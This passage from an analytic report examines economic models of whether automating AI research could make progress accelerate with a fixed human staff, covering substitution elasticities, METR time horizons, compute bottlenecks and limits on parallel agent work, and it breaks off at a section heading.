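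Benjamin Jones also expects the effect to vary by field. Very capable AI could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the tasks are cognitive, and much less in particle physics. AI research is mostly software, but it also needs compute for experiments, and limited compute could slow it even if limited human labour did not.

### How large σ is

The ceilings depend heavily on σ, which nobody has measured well for AI research. With half the tasks automated, the values of σ in use give very different results.

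| σ | Where the value comes from | Capacity at X = 3.1 | Capacity at X = 99.2 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fixed proportions | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | Jones and Tonetti | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | Median research field, from Benjamin Jones | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.61 | Tadepalli's baseline | 3.2 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 0.83 | Top of Tadepalli's range | 3.4 | 12 | 59 |
| 1 | Bazzichi and colleagues | 3.5 | 20 | None |

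At X = 3.1 the choice of σ hardly matters, since all the values from 0.3 upwards give a capacity between 2.6 and 3.5. A laboratory would struggle to tell from its experience so far whether it was heading for a ceiling of 3 or of 59, though the difference would be obvious after five more doublings.

Tadepalli took 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the economy. Models of this kind usually base their values on evidence about machines and workers across whole economies. Jones and Tonetti argue that such evidence overstates σ, which is meant to capture only how easily one task replaces another. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them on tasks already automated and also automate some tasks that people used to do. Both responses make machines and workers look easier to substitute for each other. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3, the average in one review of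 the literature, though more recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7.

The value of 0.5 comes from data on research teams. In 2019, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones estimated how a team's output depends on its members in hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and found σ below 1 in every one. This is more relevant than data on factories, but it measures how well a strong colleague makes up for a weak one. Abundant AI-written code may be better or worse than that at making up for a shortage of good experimental ideas.

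Benjamin Jones also argues from experience. A computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for one large regression, which would take a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. As with transistors, the strength of the argument depends on how large a share of research the calculation used to be. If inverting matrices had been 1% of economic research and σ were 1, a billion-fold speed-up would have raised total research output by only 23%. The particle physics example that Jones takes from the economist Bronwyn Hall is stronger evidence, because computers transformed tasks that were central to that field, and people still do a large share of the important tasks.

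### The list of human-only tasks can change

The main objection to all these ceilings is that they hold only for a fixed α, and AI keeps learning to do more. A ceiling of 5.9 would hardly constrain a company that will have automated 90% of its research before reaching that ceiling.

Economic history supports the objection. Jones and Tonetti calculate that the US private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth since 1950 if machines had kept improving at their actual rates but had taken over no more tasks. The exact figure is somewhat doubtful, because they identified the tasks machines took over by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research, a step they call heroic. Most of the benefit of better machines came from using them for more things. Machines took over many of the tasks that were weak links in 1950, so those tasks did not hold the economy back for the next 70 years.

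A fixed research staff can likewise support steady growth in research effort. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, this happens if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, because the same people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. A single round of automation gives only a one-off gain. Bazzichi and colleagues contrast most of the weak-links literature with a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and others, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. Much of the disagreement about growth is over timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), for example, calls much of Charles Jones's argument sensible but predicts far faster growth, mainly because it predicts earlier automation.

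Some human-only tasks may last, however. Agrawal and colleagues take as a working assumption that people will keep an advantage in judgement for the next ten years or so, especially where there is little data to learn from, though they don't rule out that AI will eventually match human judgement. New human tasks can also appear. Benjamin Jones points out that where one mistake can ruin a project, research teams add steps to verify the work. If only people can do this, more automation creates more human work, so Jones thinks AI that can check itself may be critical.

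In the capacity formula with σ at 0.61, the ceiling doubles each time AI takes over about 24% of the remaining human-only tasks. Suppose that happened with each doubling of AI labour, starting from X = 3.1 with half the tasks human-only. After five doublings, people would still be needed for 13% of the research while supplying 1% of the labour, but capacity would be about 55, compared with 5.5 if the human-only share had stayed at half. Under fixed proportions, AI would have to automate half of the remaining human-only tasks with each doubling for the ceiling to keep up. Judging whether automation is moving that fast requires models calibrated to data on recent AI progress.

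## Calibrated models: whether automation can outrun the human limit

Better AI eases the limit that a fixed staff puts on research by adding AI labour and by shortening the list of tasks that only people can do. But new ideas also get harder to find. If the research needed for each advance rises by more than the previous advance added to a company's research capacity, the company's progress can slow even as its capacity grows every year.

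### The conditions for acceleration

Tadepalli describes the state of AI technology with a single number, A, which grows at the proportional rate

g = δ · R^λ / A^β

R is the company's research capacity and δ is a constant. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology advances. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is below 1, doubling R less than doubles the pace of progress.

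As A rises, AI labour grows in proportion to A^η and the human-only share of tasks shrinks in proportion to 1/A^μ. With a fixed staff and fixed chips, progress keeps accelerating only if both of these conditions hold:

- AI labour grows fast enough: λη > β
- Automation spreads fast enough: λμ > (1−σ)β

Each condition compares a gain from better AI with the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. The factor 1−σ makes the automation condition easier to meet, because the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research rises faster than the human-only share falls.

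An example shows why a company needs both more AI labour and more automation. Suppose λ and β equal 1, so each doubling of the technology level doubles the research needed for the next one. The company starts with half its tasks automated and 3.1 times as much AI labour as human labour, and σ is 0.61. "AI labour only" means that AI labour doubles each time the technology level does, and "automation only" means that the human-only share halves each time. The table shows the company's position after five doublings of the technology level.

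| What improves | AI labour | Human-only share | Research capacity | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 3.1 | 50% | 3.2 | 100% |
| AI labour only | 99.2 | 50% | 5.5 | 5% |
| Automation only | 3.1 | 1.6% | 4.1 | 4% |
| Both | 99.2 | 1.6% | 100 | 98% |

When only AI labour increases, human labour becomes the limit. Capacity is close to its ceiling of 5.9, and the next advance takes 32 times as much research as the first did, so progress has nearly stopped.

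Automation on its own fails because the chips still supply the same amount of AI labour, which now has to cover almost twice as many tasks. Total labour stays at 4.1, and dividing it differently among tasks cannot raise capacity above that. Tadepalli compares growth in AI labour to population growth. Without that growth, the company has a fixed population of human and AI researchers working on problems that keep getting harder.

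When both improve together, research capacity grows about as fast as the difficulty of finding new ideas, so the pace of progress holds steady. Progress would accelerate only if AI labour more than doubled with each doubling of the technology.

### From task lengths to an automated share

Testing whether the automation condition holds requires knowing how fast the human-only share is shrinking. Nobody has published a complete list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli infers the rate from METR's *time horizon*.

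METR has a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It estimates how long each takes a skilled person, usually by timing people, and then gives the tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its fitted chance of success is 50%. A model with a four-hour horizon should succeed at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, and every 131 days from 2023 onwards. Chan and colleagues put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months. Horizons are shorter if the required chance of success is 80%, but METR found the same doubling time.

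Tadepalli then assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer, so the automated share is the share of working hours spent on tasks shorter than the horizon. To estimate how research hours are spread over tasks of different lengths, Tadepalli fits a Pareto distribution for tasks above four hours, in which the share of hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to 1/T^k. The human times in METR's suite give a k of 1.31. Each time the horizon doubles, AI therefore takes over about 60% of the remaining human-only work, whatever the horizon was before.

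Part of the growth in horizons came from training models with more computing power, which the thought experiment rules out. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software. Horizons double 2.8 times a year, so software accounts for about 1.3 of those doublings, enough to halve the human-only share about 1.7 times a year. With σ at 0.61, the ceiling on research then doubles 4.3 times a year.

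For AI labour, Tadepalli settles on 1.33 doublings a year, based on estimates of how fast the work obtained from a given amount of computing power has been growing.

To compare these gains with the rising difficulty of ideas, Tadepalli divides each by the growth in research labour over roughly the same period, about 1.24 doublings a year, which gives a rate of return. A return of 2 on AI labour would mean that each doubling of research effort yields two doublings of AI labour. Any return above 1 yields more than enough for the next doubling of effort, so progress accelerates if both returns are above 1.

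### What the calibration finds

At the baseline values, the return on automation is 3.45 and the return on AI labour is 1.07. Tadepalli then runs 200,000 draws, each time picking every input at random from a range of plausible values. The last column of the table shows, for each input, the share of the uncertainty about acceleration that would disappear if we knew that input exactly.

| Input | Baseline | Range | Uncertainty resolved |
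|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in AI work per unit of computing power, doublings a year | 1.33 | 0.6–2.9 | 45% |
| Growth in research labour, doublings a year | 1.24 | 0.9–1.7 | 11% |
| Growth in time horizon, doublings a year | 2.8 | 2.3–3.4 | 0% |
| Software's share of time-horizon growth | 46% | 31–71% | 1% |
| Pareto exponent, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 2% |
| Elasticity of substitution, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 2% |

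In 95% of the draws, the return on automation lies between 0.60 and 8.22, and the return on AI labour between 0.45 and 2.52. Both conditions hold in 49% of draws. In 37%, automation spreads fast enough but AI labour grows too slowly. In 7%, AI labour grows fast enough but automation spreads too slowly, and in the remaining 7% both are too slow. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because that figure depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence.

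The median return on automation is 2.01, well below the baseline of 3.45, because the ranges for σ and k extend much further down than up. Even so, the return on AI labour is lower than the return on automation in 80% of draws. If the model is right, slow growth in AI labour would usually be an obstacle to acceleration before a shortage of people was.

A return of 1.07 is also very close to the borderline. Under the assumptions of the five-doublings example, progress with the baseline returns would be only 25% faster after five doublings of the technology. A 7% cut in the return on AI labour would stop progress from accelerating.

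The estimate of that return is shaky. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the falling price of matching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. This measure alone would give a return of 1.36. Three estimates based on training share the other half equally. Two of them, for language models and image recognition, are close to the average. The third counts only improvements that help small and large models equally, and would give a return of about 0.1 on its own.

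The figure for research labour could be wrong in either direction. It is based on total staff at the leading laboratories, including those who don't do research. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown only about 23% a year. Using that rate would raise the return on AI labour above 4, though the sector is only a rough proxy for the leading laboratories. Counting the computing power used for experiments as a research input would lower the return to 0.8.

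### Testing the assumptions

The Pareto fit uses only the 15 tasks in METR's suite that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. The suite has 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, but only five of them have a successful human attempt. The model still extends the curve to tasks lasting weeks or months, which matter most once AI can do the shorter ones.

The fit also depends on where the tail is assumed to start. Starting it at one hour instead of four lowers k from 1.31 to 0.52 and gives a return on automation of about 1.4, still above 1. If software also accounts for only 31% of the growth in horizons, the return drops to about 0.9. With everything else at baseline, the automation condition fails only if k is below 0.38, meaning that each doubling of the horizon automates less than a quarter of the remaining work.

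Task length is harder to defend as the only measure of difficulty. A researcher may take an hour to choose the next experiment and a week to write the code for it, yet AI does far more of the coding than of the choosing. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring, a clear scope and little outside context. METR rates them for sixteen kinds of messiness found in real work, and the average task has about three. As an example of what the horizon can miss, Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

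Anthropic's own records allow a rough check of the time-horizon method. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If we count the rest as human-only, the human-only share fell from 99% to 74% in five months, or about one halving a year. The time-horizon method implies about 3.7 halvings a year before removing the effect of computing power. Putting the slower rate into Tadepalli's formula lowers the return on automation from 3.45 to about 0.95, which would make human labour a tighter limit than AI labour.

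These data cover one company over five months, and Claude did the rating. The measure also counts a task as human-only even if AI does large parts of it, so it probably understates automation. But it measures the automated share far more directly than the time horizon does, and it makes the 80% result look less robust than it does in the simulation.

The assumption that the inputs are independent matters less. Faster software progress would probably raise both the supply of AI labour and the range of tasks AI can do, so the two conditions are more likely to hold together than independent draws imply. But the AI-labour condition holds in only 56% of draws and the automation condition in about 85%. If those figures are right, both hold between 41% and 56% of the time, however the inputs are related.

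### Whether progress is already accelerating

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI is contributing enough to research now. They combine everything AI does for research into one number, rather than modelling individual tasks. This number is how much research productivity rises when AI capabilities improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7.

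They estimate that algorithmic efficiency, the capability a company gets from a given amount of training compute, has roughly tripled each year while research inputs have also tripled. So each tripling has required about three times the research effort of the one before. A tripling of efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For progress to sustain itself with fixed inputs, those seven points have to make research about three times as productive, which works out to a gain of roughly 15% per point.

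The actual gain per point appears to be lower. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think even that is too high, because the fourfold figure is probably an overestimate and human labour is only part of what research needs. To reach 15% a point over those 16 points, AI would have had to make research about ten times as productive.

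However, an average over 16 points doesn't show whether the gain per point has changed recently. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would have been about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising.

The threshold is also uncertain. Anson Ho estimated in 2026 that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year when later stages of training are included. That would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated gain. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, the threshold should be higher.

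These results are consistent with Tadepalli's, because Tadepalli's conditions describe the long run, when AI supplies nearly all the labour. Until then, doubling AI labour less than doubles research capacity, even where people are not the limit. With a return of 1.07, progress would not accelerate until AI supplied about 93% of the labour.

In this model, acceleration therefore requires a small human share of labour, at least when people are not the bottleneck. When there is 3.1 times as much AI labour as human labour, AI supplies 76% of the total, which is too little. The ratio would have to reach about 14, which is a little over two more doublings. If the return were 1.4, a human share of 28% would be low enough.

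### When AI does all the research

Most earlier estimates start from the assumption that AI has already automated research completely. This removes both the human limit and the automation condition, so acceleration depends only on whether the return to research effort, *r*, is above 1.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* provides the estimates of *r* that Chan and colleagues use. The central values for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, at 1.89, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two areas extend well below 1.

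Chan and colleagues use averages across the three areas, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which make *r* about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after nine doublings, or about 17 months.

A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although researchers working in parallel usually duplicate some of each other's work. This may be because computing power was growing at the same time and some of its effect was attributed to the researchers. The timing is not very sensitive to λ. Setting it to 1 and keeping *r* at 1.4 delays the tenfold speed-up from 17 months to about 23.

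The size of *r* matters much more. With Tadepalli's return of 1.07 and β still at 1.01, progress takes about seven years to become ten times as fast, and software has to double in quality about 47 times along the way, an improvement of more than 100 trillion-fold. A return just above 1 counts as self-sustaining acceleration in all of these models, but in practice it might look like steady progress for years.

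Software progress might also reach its limits first. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) assumes that software can improve by a factor of between a million and 10 quadrillion after full automation before it reaches those limits, and that the return to research falls along the way. The initial return is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and progress accelerates in about 60% of cases.

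In this model, much of the speed-up comes when the company first deploys the AI researchers. The company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, so research labour increases 900-fold. Because the computing power for experiments stays the same, software progress speeds up only about eightfold in the median case. The model gives about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress happen within one year, and about a 20% chance for ten years. The authors call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact figures.

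Forethought also assumes that nobody pauses the work to understand what the AI systems have done, check that it is safe or assess the legal risks. In a company that required such checks, a fixed staff could still limit the pace.

### Feedback between software, chips and the economy

A company whose software improves slowly might still see progress accelerate if better AI also led to better chips, or earned money to buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several connected sectors. An advance in one sector can make research in another more productive, and higher output pays for more research in all of them.

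Sectors that speed up each other's research can accelerate together even when none could sustain acceleration alone. Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.6% and chip research by 0.5%, while a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.6% and software research by 0.5%. Growth accelerates only if each 1% improvement speeds up research by more than 1%, so either field would slow down on its own. If both improve by 1%, research in each speeds up by 1.1%, and growth accelerates.

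In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and automate 5% of research elsewhere. The model reaches a singularity, where output becomes infinite in finite time, within six years. Real output can't become infinite, so the result is best read as growth too fast for the model to describe. They also find that hard-to-automate tasks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. This agrees with Tadepalli's automation condition, though Tadepalli excludes gains from new chips or higher spending.

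Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that each kind of feedback would sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These odds are judgements, not estimates from data. Chip production, rated the most likely to work, is also the slowest because it needs new factories. If acceleration came from chip production, a fixed staff of AI researchers might matter less, but the staff of chip companies and construction firms would matter more.

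The models therefore reach different results partly because they answer different questions.

| Model | How much research AI does | What stays fixed | Main data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | A growing share, never all | Human labour and chips for running AI | Time horizons, software efficiency, staff numbers | Acceleration in 49% of draws |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Whatever it contributes now | Human labour and computing power | Capability index, staff surveys | Gain of 9% a point, threshold 15% |
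| Chan and colleagues | All of it | Computing power | Past progress and numbers of published authors | Ten times as fast in about 17 months |
| Forethought | All of it | Computing power | Past progress, small surveys, judgement | Acceleration in about 60% of cases |
| Davidson and colleagues | All software research, 5% elsewhere | Neither technology nor research spending | Trends in AI progress | Singularity within six years |

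Of the five models, only Tadepalli's derives the spread of automation from data and keeps people in the model throughout. It is therefore the most useful for judging the effect of a fixed human staff, though it can't describe what happens if AI eventually does everything. It includes the benefit of AI having better research judgement than the best people only as a gain in efficiency on tasks AI already does.

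### Past trends and a future with fixed inputs

All these calculations use past data to predict a situation that has not happened yet. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains the usual reasoning, which is that if algorithms have improved faster than the research inputs behind them, returns must be high enough for AI researchers to sustain acceleration. But research staff and computing power both grew quickly during the years that supply the data, while the thought experiment holds them fixed.

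Much of the past improvement may have depended on growth in training compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Tadepalli uses, accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but about 2.6-fold of it came from changes that help more as models get larger. If training compute had stopped growing, researchers might have found far smaller gains. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips each year. With a fixed supply, they would have had a reason to look for other methods.

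Returns can also fall once AI has used up the improvements it is good at finding. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on chips. If this code already achieves 50% of the maximum possible speed, AI can make it at most twice as fast. A company's progress could accelerate because of such gains, then slow down when it depends on something AI can't yet improve. A year or two of accelerating progress would therefore not prove that the acceleration could continue with a fixed staff.

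Better data could narrow some of this uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories randomly vary how much labour and experimental compute each research team gets, which would separate the effects of the two that are mixed together in the historical record. A much cheaper substitute would be to ask a laboratory's managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

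## Statistical estimates: whether computing power or duplicated effort binds first

Most of the calibrated models treat AI research as the product of labour alone. But a new training method is of little use until someone has trained a model with it, which takes chips and time. If a laboratory is short of either, hiring people or adding agents won't speed up its research much.

### Whether labour can replace experiments

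A laboratory with few chips might compensate with labour, by choosing its experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. But if every good idea eventually needs a large test, extra labour can't replace the chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to settle which is true from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. They estimate the elasticity σ between research compute and labour, not between different research tasks.

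Over that decade, computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Whitfill and Wu measured how much each company's research compute per employee responded to this change. With 27 observations, one per company per year, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

They then assumed that research needs experiments close in size to the company's largest models, rather than compute as such. This lowered the estimate of σ to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour and large experiments must be combined in fixed proportions.

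The same purchases can give a high or a low σ, depending on whether we count raw compute or full-size experiments. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by giving each employee 400 times as much of it. If we count raw compute, σ is 2.6. But suppose the company's largest model also takes 400 times as much compute to train as before. Each employee can then run the same number of full-size experiments as at the start, even though each one costs 40 times as much relative to wages. Because the number of experiments per employee hasn't changed despite the higher price, σ for experiments is zero.

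Whitfill and Wu give a reason to doubt the higher figure. Their estimate fell sharply when they accounted for the size of training runs, which should have made no difference if raw compute were what mattered.

However, the data behind the lower figure are weaker. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute every year, as OpenAI reportedly did in 2024. The number of full-size experiments a company can run depends on this ratio, so the assumption in effect held that number constant. The near-zero σ therefore reflects only staff numbers, which barely responded to relative prices after allowing for the growth of training runs. The equation fits the data almost perfectly, but this is unsurprising because training compute appears on both sides of it.

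The assumed ratio of research compute to training compute may be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, which would mean research used about nine times as much compute as final training. An error in the ratio could make both estimates of σ wrong, but only if the true ratio changed over time. The staff numbers also include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites.

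Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different data.

| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 is below 1 and the main estimate is above it. The figure of 1.49 has a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could also be below 1. The estimates for full-size experiments look more stable, though nearly all of them depend on the same assumed ratio.

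### What the estimates mean for a fixed staff

Suppose AI can do everything a researcher does and the supply of chips is fixed. If σ is above 1, progress in Whitfill and Wu's model accelerates only if the return to research effort, *r*, is above 1, which is the usual condition. If σ is below 1, the chip supply limits how much research can be done. Progress would then accelerate only if ideas got easier to find over time, and in that case a fixed human staff could have produced acceleration without any AI.

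Compute can prevent acceleration even if σ is exactly 1. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research rises when that input rises by 1%. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models. At that share, doubling labour while holding compute fixed raises research by only 26%. Progress then accelerates only if *r* is above 3, and the central estimates are 1.2 to 1.9. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* makes a similar adjustment and gets a return below 1.

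Even with σ below 1, extra labour can speed up progress a lot before reaching a limit. In an example from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, σ is about 0.83, and an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast on today's chips. With compute and labour equally weighted, the same formula gives a limit of nearly 300 times the current speed at σ = 0.89, but only twice the current speed at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0, extra labour adds nothing once there is enough to run all the experiments the chips allow. Whitfill and Wu's estimates therefore range from no limit on the speed-up to no benefit from more labour.

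For a company with a fixed human staff, a σ of 2.58 would mean that chips are not a hard limit, so a shortage of people for the human-only tasks could well hold research back. If σ is near zero and experiments are scarce, five doublings of AI labour could cut the human share from 24% to 1% without speeding up research, and hiring more people wouldn't help much either.

We can't tell from a low σ whether labour or compute is scarce today. One hint is that OpenAI increased the share of its research compute going to coding agents 100-fold, from what must have been 1% or less. It would have had little reason to do this if experiments had been its only constraint. But each such shift makes labour more plentiful relative to experiments, so the balance may already have changed.

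### Getting more out of each chip

A company that lacks the computing power for large experiments can run small ones instead, if they predict what will happen at full size. If runs a thousandth of the size are reliable, the company can test a thousand ideas with the computing power of one full-size run. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI is no better than people at extrapolating from small experiments to large ones. If it is better, AI labour could replace experiments more easily than their low estimate suggests.

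This approach may gain little for the most valuable ideas. According to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

Better algorithms can reduce the compute an experiment needs. If a model of a given ability takes half as much compute to train, the same chips can train twice as many such models. But if the company uses the same improvement to make its largest models better, it can't run more experiments at the scale of its best model, because the ratio of research compute to training compute stays the same.

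Whitfill has also suggested that σ may fall over time. Progress could then accelerate for a while and taper off once σ drops below 1.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, called the 2025 findings inconclusive and did not offer a new estimate. They proposed giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute. This would be expensive, but they point out that a company could vary AI rather than human labour. It could double a team's agents for a month without hiring anyone. This would show how well AI labour replaces experiments, though not what an extra person is worth.

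### Why twice the researchers make less than twice the progress

A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output, because it can do the same thing twice. Repeating research is much less useful, since a second copy of a paper describing the same algorithm is worth almost nothing, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. More researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

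Standard models allow for duplicated effort with the exponent λ. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 41% faster, and a hundredfold increase makes it ten times as fast. Each added researcher speeds up progress by less than the one before, but in these models a company with enough researchers could still make progress arbitrarily fast.

Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test possible improvements, probably several times over. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) credits Trammell with the same point, that extra researchers eventually have almost nothing useful to do because progress has to wait for experiments that can only happen one after another.

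In Trammell's model, useful research effort equals the amount of research labour and other inputs, up to the amount that can work in parallel. "Parallelization technology" raises that limit. It includes anything that helps divide and coordinate work, such as software for managing teams of agents or a simulator that lets engineers test many factory designs at once.

What happens after full automation depends on how fast the ceiling rises. Suppose AI labour has just reached the ceiling, and each doubling of the technology level doubles the research needed for the next doubling but quadruples AI labour.

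| Rise in the ceiling with each doubling of technology | Pace of progress after five doublings |
|---|---|
| Fourfold, as fast as AI labour | 32 times as fast |
| Threefold | 7.6 times as fast |
| Twofold | Unchanged |

These rows correspond to Trammell's three cases. If the ceiling keeps up with AI labour, the standard models are right. If it rises more slowly than AI labour but faster than the difficulty of research, progress still accelerates, but less. If it only keeps pace with the difficulty, automation may speed up the company's progress without making it keep accelerating.

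Trammell thinks a lack of researchers and equipment has usually limited research more than this ceiling has. A few thousand human researchers may be far below the ceiling, but millions of AI researchers may be near or above it. Each agent added above the ceiling would lower the human share of labour without changing the speed of research.

### How well agents work in parallel

Agents should be easier to coordinate than people because they can share code, experiment logs and their entire context without any training. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-off rise in the ceiling. But copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have advanced faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred copies of Einstein. A few people who think differently from the model could therefore be worth more than their share of the labour implies.

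Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment, which compared one agent with four independent agents with the same total budget. On three of four tasks, the average result was 10% to 21% better with four agents. On the fourth, improving a small language model's training, there was no difference.

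Even that last result is fairly encouraging for parallel work. Each of the four agents did about a quarter of the work, so with enough chips they could have matched the single agent in about a quarter of the time. But the test doesn't show what would happen with 400 agents, and both arrangements eventually stalled. Over the second half of the budget, the parallel agents improved their average score on a programming-contest problem by only 1.2%.

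Tan and colleagues found that the agents made smaller changes as their records of past attempts grew. When a team of four communicating agents deleted its history and restarted from its best solution, it improved by a further 9.2%, compared with 1.4% for a team that carried on as before. The restart also cost less.

Better organisation also helped in *AReaL-RSI* (2026), where agents wrote code to run calculations on chips. Agents that shared what they had learned and had specialised roles wrote code that ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than code from agents working independently. Their code ran in up to 33.9% less time than code from agents that only shared what they had learned, so in at least one case sharing without roles led to slower code than working independently.

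Tasks in which each step depends on the last are much less suitable for teams. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, every arrangement with several agents did 39% to 70% worse on sequential reasoning than a single agent. Agents in *ResearchGym*, a test published in February 2026 and based on real AI research, were also poor at starting parallel experiments and keeping them going, though newer models may be better.

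*ENPIRE* (2026) reports that adding agents drastically cut the time it took to find a reliable way to control a robot. But each new agent came with its own robot, so the capacity for experiments grew as fast as the labour. The result shows that the work could run in parallel, but not that adding agents would have helped without the extra robots.

### Waiting for training runs

The largest AI models take months to train. Training is a long chain of small updates, each starting from the result of the one before, so a company can't do them all at once. Trammell explains that more compute allows more training runs side by side, but speeding up each chain of calculations takes better technology, such as faster chips. Adding researchers to a run already under way does very little to shorten it.

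If each new model takes three months of research and three months of training, even instant research could only double the rate at which new models appear. Agents might get some improvements sooner, such as more efficient code for running the existing model. But a feedback loop that depends on a newly trained model has to wait for training to finish.

The company could choose shorter runs. Halving a run on the same chips halves the training compute, and with algorithmic efficiency tripling every year, software progress takes over seven months to make up for the loss, which is too long to justify saving six weeks. If efficiency tripled every month, software progress would make up for the loss in 19 days, and the shorter run would make sense. Training time is therefore a bigger obstacle to starting an acceleration than to continuing one.

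### Telling the limits apart

A company would see different signs depending on what is holding its research back.

| | People are the limit | Compute is the limit | Parallel work is the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What waits | Finished results wait for someone to judge them | Planned experiments wait for chips | The next step waits for the current experiment |
| Twice as many people | Much faster | Little change | Little change |
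| Twice as many agents | Little change | Little change | Little change, more duplicated work |
| Twice the experimental compute | Little change | Much faster | Little change |
| What else would help | Automating human-only tasks | More informative small experiments | Faster chips, better coordination |

Adding agents makes little difference in any of the three columns. A company that doubled its agents and saw no improvement would know that it had enough AI labour, but not what it was short of. To find out, it would have to vary the number of people and the amount of compute separately. If doubling both still made little difference, the limit would probably be how much of the work can be done in parallel.

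## Company records: how much AI labour works beside each researcher

A company has to know how much AI labour it has before it can tell which of these limits applies. OpenAI and Anthropic published internal records in 2026. OpenAI's mostly cover how long its agents run and what that time would cost at list prices. Anthropic's cover code, tasks and its staff's estimates of their own productivity.

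### Agent time per researcher at OpenAI

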